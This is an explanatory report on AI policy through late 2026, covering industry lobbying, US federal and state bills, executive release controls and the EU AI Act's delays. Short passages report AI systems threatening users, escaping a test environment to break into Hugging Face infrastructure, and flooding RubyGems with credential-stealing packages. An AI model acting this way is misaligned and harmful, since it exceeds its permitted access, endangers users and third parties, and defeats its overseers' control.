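Deadlock in Congress normally protects companies from new rules, but it works against AI companies that want Congress to override state laws, because those laws stay in place if Congress does nothing. Several of these companies and their investors have responded by spending heavily on elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes groups with money from OpenAI's leadership and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigning to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

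### What AI companies spent

Organisations that lobby the federal government must disclose how much they spend. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level. Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier level. If those earlier levels are from the first half of 2025, each company spent roughly $1.2 million then. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years.

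Lobbying spending grew fastest at the newer companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). The largest companies still spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first three months of the year, 11 companies and their trade associations spent $20 million (Issue One, 2026, *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*).

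These figures leave out a lot of influence. Baumgartner and colleagues noted that the disclosure law does not cover urging citizens to contact Congress, testifying at hearings or sending formal comments on proposed rules.

Spending on elections was far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million before the November midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The centre, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, argues that these donors were copying the cryptocurrency industry.

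*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing super PAC networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. We would expect this split from the 98-issue study, since a rich group on one side tends to draw out a rich group on the other.

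AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. The largest general election expenditure was the $4.8 million that Leading the Future's groups spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, which undercut the idea that voters wanted less regulation.

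Cryptocurrency groups also fared badly. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the day after the election. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

Spokespeople can make election results look much better by counting races their candidates were already likely to win. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) showed that it won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks such groups' power in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of them, so visible defeats weaken it.

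Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, which seems too strong. The Republicans it backed also lost, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains much of the outcome. Opponents of a federal rule don't need to win most races, because 41 senators can stop a bill. The defeats matter more for companies that want Congress to override state laws, because an override requires a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president.

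### Asking for more evidence first

Defenders of existing policy don't have to prove that it works. Baumgartner and colleagues found that defenders lobbied less than challengers, and that one useful tactic was to raise doubts about a proposal, such as whether it would cost more than its supporters said or have unintended consequences.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have often used calls for more evidence in this way. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased research and told the press that nobody yet knew enough to act. To show how alike such arguments are, the paper prints three quotations without their sources, for readers to guess who said them. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".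 The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third quotation comes from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

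The similarity between the quotations is weaker evidence than it seems, because opponents of any proposal will express doubts about it, including opponents who are right. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of such catastrophes are therefore not meaningful.

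Casper and colleagues argue, more convincingly, that companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. If nobody requires companies to disclose such failures, lawmakers who wait for evidence may never get it.

The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how developers work and often produces information, as nutrition labels do. According to the paper, limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they would supply the missing knowledge. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.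 As of February 2025, by the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

The best reply is that early rules can be wrong and hard to remove. Seventeen researchers argue in an article that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues object that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. The ties are relevant, but they do not make the argument wrong.

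The veto points that block good rules also protect bad ones after they pass. The EU's 2002 rules on cookies, for example, have outlasted the proposal to replace them. Process rules can become outdated too. Casper and colleagues call the cost of mistakenly covering a few extra companies "practically negligible", but they offer no estimate. Their case is still strong for simple requirements such as registration, because mistakenly requiring a company to register creates some paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban can keep a useful product off the market.

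### Is law simply slower than technology?

A common explanation for missing technology rules that does not involve lobbying is the "pacing problem", the idea that technology changes faster than lawmakers can respond. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a related dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it has become expensive.

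Ido Sivan-Sevilla, a scholar of technology policy, thinks this explanation is too simple. In The Regulatory Review's *Why Is Tech Regulation so Hard?*, he blames mismatched interests and unequal power, and gives six causes:

- Legislators write vague rules, which companies then interpret to suit themselves.
- Regulators cannot see inside the products they are supposed to monitor.
- Companies have little reason to comply when a rule threatens the way they make money.
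- Regulators have fewer staff and less expertise than the companies they oversee.
- Lobbyists influence each stage of policymaking, and officials hesitate to stop profitable practices.
- Society comes to depend on existing technology, so alternatives become hard to imagine.

Most of these causes concern what happens after a rule exists, so they help explain weak enforcement better than they explain why Congress passes nothing. The sixth closely resembles the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, so the two accounts overlap more than Sivan-Sevilla suggests.

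The American record still suggests that rules fail to arrive mainly because of opposing interests rather than the speed of technological change. Congress can act quickly when nobody powerful objects, as it did with the 1998 children's privacy law. The dispute over a general privacy law has lasted far longer, even though the disputed issues, preemption and the right to sue, have little to do with how the technology works and legislators understood both in 2019.

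Speed matters more in Europe. Officials there had already decided to regulate AI but struggled to keep up, first with ChatGPT and then with the technical standards.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. Opponents may not need to defeat a rule if they can delay it for long enough. Governments disagreed over the EU's ePrivacy proposal for so long that newer technology helped make its text outdated.

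## What became of the AI laws expected since 2023?

In 2023, politicians in several countries spoke as if AI laws would come soon. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, was improving quickly.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" for increasingly powerful models. He suggested a federal agency to license the largest ones. In June Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, presented a plan for AI legislation with a timetable of months rather than years.

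On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that his adviser Bruce Reed called "the strongest set of actions" any government had taken on AI safety. Two days later Britain opened the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

The UK, which hosted the summit, had promised less regulation than headlines about the event suggested. A week earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Schumer did give a timetable for a law, but nobody had drafted it.

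### An order that lasted 15 months

Schumer held nine private forums where senators heard from executives, researchers and union leaders. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published the resulting roadmap, which proposed $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and left any rules to committees. In Kingdon's terms, senators had a recognised problem and plenty of attention, but no ready proposal. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a law on frontier AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, does not regulate the development of powerful models.

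Biden's order mostly told agencies to study AI or write guidance, but one part bound companies. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations had to tell the government and share its safety-test results. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make these reports routine but never finished it. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, so a forecaster who counted the reporting requirement as a binding rule in 2023 was right for less than 15 months.

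### California's second attempt

California came close to a much stricter rule in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Both houses passed the bill easily. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California members of Congress.

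Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so in more than four decades, so his veto alone stopped the bill.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement, which left it close to the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and it has applied since January 2026.

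New York followed a similar path. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, in June 2025. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law's main duties apply from 1 January 2027.

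A 2023 prediction that some American authority would have enforceable frontier AI rules by early 2026 would have been right, although most people at the time were watching Congress.

### The failed attempts to stop state laws

By 2025 many technology companies were asking Congress to limit state AI regulation. In May the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters chose that bill because the Senate can pass certain budget bills with a simple majority rather than 60 votes.

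On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, but that margin overstates the opposition. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to include the moratorium, voted to remove it once a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed and defeat was certain. As with the accounting bill after Enron, almost nobody wanted to be recorded on the losing side.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Commerce Department had to name the onerous laws by 11 March 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt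 State AI Laws*. But only a court or Congress can cancel a state law, and on 20 March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

States kept passing AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. The count covers AI bills of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the odds of a frontier safety law. In May 2026 the CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

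California went further in September 2026, when it set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These systems brought back a little of what SB 1047 had proposed. On the signing deadline, Newsom approved 13 more AI bills, including one that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone.

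### A federal bill that keeps changing

The most serious federal proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan showing whether their models posed a "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The plan would also have to cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model might get around human oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

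In return, the draft would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years, but not state laws on how people use the models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but state legislatures could not have added to them.

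Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law. Their objection was strongest on child safety and consumer protection, where states had already done more than the draft would. On frontier safety, the draft was in some ways tougher than the state laws, because its daily fines can soon add up to more than California's maximum for one violation.

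Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

House committees approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of them would require transparency, incident reporting and audits from developers of advanced AI. The American privacy bill of 2022 also cleared committee but never reached the floor. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected that week, although the House was about to vote on a narrow bill to protect residents from the cost of powering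 data centres.

In September, Congress seemed to have an opening to pass AI laws. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected the process to be slow. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Fast-tracking a bill usually requires every senator's consent, so the failure is weak evidence of how many senators supported the bills.

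On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. The new version would set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in place. Most Democrats will find that easier to support, but it removes the main reason companies wanted a federal law. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text. The bill has until early January to pass, and any successor would have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

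### Control over releases without a new law

While these bills were pending, the federal government gained real power over when companies could release their models, through an executive order that disclaimed such power and an export-control directive to one company.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusual hacking abilities. The White House prepared an order under which the government would test such models before release, then cancelled the signing ceremony hours before it began. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had called to object, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Part of the concern was that a voluntary review could lead to mandatory licensing.

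Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in the earlier draft (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). It also included a clause stating that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

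On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American export controls can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It presumably did so because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

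Anthropic later said the US government had acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported this explanation on 1 July, after the controls had ended. Access to Fable 5 returned gradually, while Mythos 5 was at first restored only to American organisations.

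The government also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, so on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" on social media. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July. In August officials reportedly finished the voluntary testing framework that the June order required, but they did not publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner had already made this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes much of what Trump does. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same view in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which described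 the voluntary scheme as involuntary preapproval in practice. The technology journalist Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated GPT-5.6 as the test of whether the government had singled out Anthropic.

Their evidence is two releases in one summer. No published rule requires developers to submit models for approval, and OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Conner replies that OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its best products, so it could hardly treat the request as optional. Conner seems right about June, but that doesn't show that every later release needed permission.

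The arrangement also lacks the published criteria, known deadline and right of appeal that make a normal licence useful to a company. A developer could not find out in advance what would satisfy the government. The June directive to Anthropic was binding, because breaking export controls carries heavy penalties, but it applied to one company for 19 days. The testing framework remains officially voluntary.

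Few people had predicted that the executive branch would intervene in the AI industry under its existing powers. In 2023, Altman and others proposed a licensing system that Congress would create. The Trump administration had promised to keep government out of the industry's way, but it intervened company by company, a practice that Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called a "shadow AI policy" in June. The Commerce Department, like the nuclear regulators, already had the powers it used, so it did not need Congress to pass a law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes such broad executive discretion as the administration's preferred way of governing.

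Officials who can impose a control in a day can lift it just as quickly, so a planner could not have relied on the June controls to keep a dangerous model off the market until August.

By September the White House was again relying on promises from AI companies. On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, committing their companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

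### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two weeks later the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would come in 2025. Ministers then delayed it, reportedly to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and in June 2025 delayed it again in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Britain still has no such law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' agreement.

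Veto points explain little of this, because Labour had a majority of more than 150 in the House of Commons and could have passed a short bill whenever it wanted. The government's priorities changed, partly because it put economic growth and relations with Washington ahead of an election promise.

Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, as part of a bill that would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. In 2023 it said that the act would come into force no sooner than 2025. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations, so critics objected that legislators could not know what they were voting for. The government proposed amendments in late 2023, and a House of Commons committee was still working through the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced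 his resignation on 6 January 2025 and suspended Parliament, which caused all unfinished government bills to lapse. The next government's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that it would not bring the act back in its old form.

South Korea was in worse political disorder. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him on 14 December. On 26 December the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with 260 votes out of 264. The act took effect as scheduled on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and to manage risks in high-impact areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties.

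South Korea's act was easier to pass than its American counterparts for several reasons. The country has one legislative chamber and no state laws to preempt. The act combined 19 bills and offered the industry public support for research and data centres along with the new duties. An earlier version had also lapsed with the previous Assembly in May 2024.

The South Korean law's largest fine, however, is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is negligible for a large AI company. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A forecaster should have expected the act to apply by January 2026, but had good reason to doubt that it would change how frontier developers behave.

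The table sorts these expectations by the six ways a rule can fail to arrive. Unlike the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's AI law, none of the rules in the table was postponed after enactment.

| Expectation | Outcome by December 2026 | Kind of non-arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Congress passes AI legislation within months (2023) | No frontier AI law | Not enacted |
| Biden's order makes developers report on their largest models (2023) | Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department finished its regulation | Repealed |
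| California regulates frontier developers through SB 1047 (2024) | Newsom vetoed it; the milder SB 53 has applied since January 2026 | Late and weakened |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it (2025) | Hochul signed it with smaller fines; main duties apply from January 2027 | Weakened |
| Congress stops state AI laws for ten years (2025) | The Senate removed the moratorium 99–1 | Not enacted |
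| Congress passes the Obernolte–Trahan proposal (2026) | The FRONTIER Act is still in the House, under revision | Not enacted |
| Britain binds the most powerful AI developers (2024) | Ministers deferred the bill repeatedly | Not enacted |
| Canada's AI and Data Act applies from 2025 at the earliest (2023) | Lapsed in January 2025 | Not enacted |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act applies from January 2026 (2024) | Applied on time, with no fines for at least a year | Unenforced at first |
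| The US government will not license AI models (June 2026) | The Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and OpenAI limited a third at the government's request | None: control arrived without a general rule |

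## Why do rules slip after they have been passed?

President Biden signed a law on 24 April 2024 that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. Colorado's governor signed a broad AI law on 17 May, and the Council of the EU approved the AI Act four days later. Anyone who had predicted that one of these laws would pass was right. But the US government did not enforce the TikTok law for its first year, Colorado repealed its AI law before it took effect, and the EU postponed the AI Act's strictest duties.

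### The AI Act's old and new dates

The AI Act has always had more than one start date. The original dates below come from *Article 113, EU AI Act*, and the current ones from the law that amended it, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
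| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
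| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 for products, but it will exempt some systems for much longer. The high-risk duties do not cover a system that was on the market before they start to apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it for years without meeting those duties. Many systems will probably lose this exemption because they are updated often, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

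Lawmakers changed some duties as well as dates. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough. AI in machinery will mostly come under the EU's separate machinery law, which the Commission must update with comparable requirements by August 2028. The high-risk requirements are largely intact.

### Late standards and official denials

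In the preamble to the amendment, lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, a year before the Act passed. They missed an August 2025 deadline that had already been extended from April. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

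The EU AI Act required each member state to name its enforcement authorities by August 2025. A year later, only five of the 27 had given the Commission a confirmed contact point, and three more had given a provisional one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission had until February 2026 to publish guidelines for companies on which systems count as high-risk, but it published only a draft that May.

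Companies had been asking for more time well before then. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Siemens, Philips and the AI developer Mistral, requested a two-year "clock-stop" (Kroet, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, 2025). The next day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period" (European Commission, transcript of *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). In September another official told the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November.

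The September statement was literally true, because the Commission never proposed to pause the whole Act. But anyone who relied on these denials to predict when the high-risk duties would start was proved wrong within months. The state of the standards was a better guide. At the July briefing, a journalist pointed out that nobody expected the standards before summer 2026, when the duties were due to start, and Regnier could not give a date.

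The Commission first proposed that the duties for stand-alone systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The European branch of the trade group CCIA asked lawmakers to drop the link to standards and use the latest dates, as Niestadt (2026) noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The final law did so. CCIA's request may not have caused the change, since companies of every kind like a date they can plan around. With fixed dates, the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready early.

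The amendment took about eight months to pass, compared with more than three years for the Act itself, and it entered into force six days before the stand-alone duties would have begun on 2 August. That deadline probably helped it pass quickly, because without a deal many companies would have faced duties they had no agreed way of meeting.

Campaigners suspect that lobbying mattered more than the missing standards. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's wider package of digital proposals with industry lobbying papers and finds close matches. The digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The matches show that officials and companies wanted similar things, but they don't show whether lobbying changed the proposals.

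The July 2025 letter also sought a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, and the EU refused. Those duties needed no standards from CEN and CENELEC, so the refusal suggests that the missing standards did matter for the other duties. But the general-purpose duties were also only a month away, which left no time to amend the law, and this could explain the refusal too.

### The duties that began on time

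Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological attacks and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules a year later (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

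These duties were easier to start on time. A single office in Brussels enforces them, so they did not have to wait for 27 governments. Companies can also follow a voluntary code of practice in place of formal standards. Experts chosen by the Commission finished drafting the code in July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties applied.

Even so, companies do not always know what the duties cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

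The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) traces the problem partly to the Act's definition of a "serious incident". Lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI products and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. It covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, which probably means physical property. Many cyberattacks would fall outside it. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts.

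The Act began to apply to the largest AI developers roughly when lawmakers had said it would, but its main duties for companies that sell hiring software are still a year away.

The Commission has also dropped a proposed law that would have helped people sue over harm from AI systems. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A separate directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI.

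### Colorado: enacted, delayed, replaced

Colorado's 2024 act covered much the same systems as the EU's high-risk rules, those that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or health care. Companies would have had to use reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in such decisions. They would also have had to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of their systems, notify consumers, and let them correct errors and appeal. The attorney general could enforce these duties, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

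Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026, so its opponents immediately had a deadline for changing it. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, several competing bills died, and legislators agreed at the last minute only to delay the act until 30 June 2026 (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026).

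In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act was unconstitutional, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked Colorado from enforcing the act (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it that summer anyway, while the state prepared new legislation (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, about six weeks before the old act would have applied.

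Colorado's replacement law dropped the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, one of several broad duties that legislators removed, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It also dropped the risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that legislators kept transparency, documentation and consumer rights, but only where an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. A job applicant rejected by a company's software should still learn that the software played a part. But this law will not specifically require the company to check beforehand whether its software is biased, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

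Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months after the original date. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) points out that the attorney general has until the same day to issue regulations explaining "materially influence", so companies may not know whether the law covers them until it takes effect. Taft also expects further challenges from the federal government and industry.

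### TikTok: upheld in court and not enforced

Congress never changed the TikTok law. It had passed with large majorities, including 79 to 18 in the Senate, and set a deadline of 19 January 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available could face fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, and TikTok briefly went offline.

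On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was well advanced, which it was not. Trump renewed the pause repeatedly anyway. His attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured Apple, Google and others in writing that they had broken no law by carrying the app.

Few people had both a reason to challenge the pause in enforcing the TikTok ban and the legal standing to do so. The app had about 170 million American users, most of whom were presumably glad to keep it, and Congress did not push for enforcement. In January 2026, a year after the deadline, a group of mainly American investors took over the US business, with ByteDance keeping just under 20 percent.

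The Supreme Court had upheld this law, and it was in force and backed by enormous fines, but its enforcement still depended on one official's willingness to act. Forecasters usually treat a Supreme Court victory as the end of the uncertainty about a law.

### How often agencies miss deadlines

Congress often sets deadlines for agencies to write rules, and agencies often miss them. The law professor Richard Lazarus reported in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law* (1991) that the Environmental Protection Agency had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines Congress had set for it.

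Deadlines seem to help a little. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell studied a large set of federal rulemakings and found that agencies acted somewhat faster when a statute set a date. But an agency that misses the date rarely faces a penalty. Usually somebody has to sue, and the court then sets another deadline.

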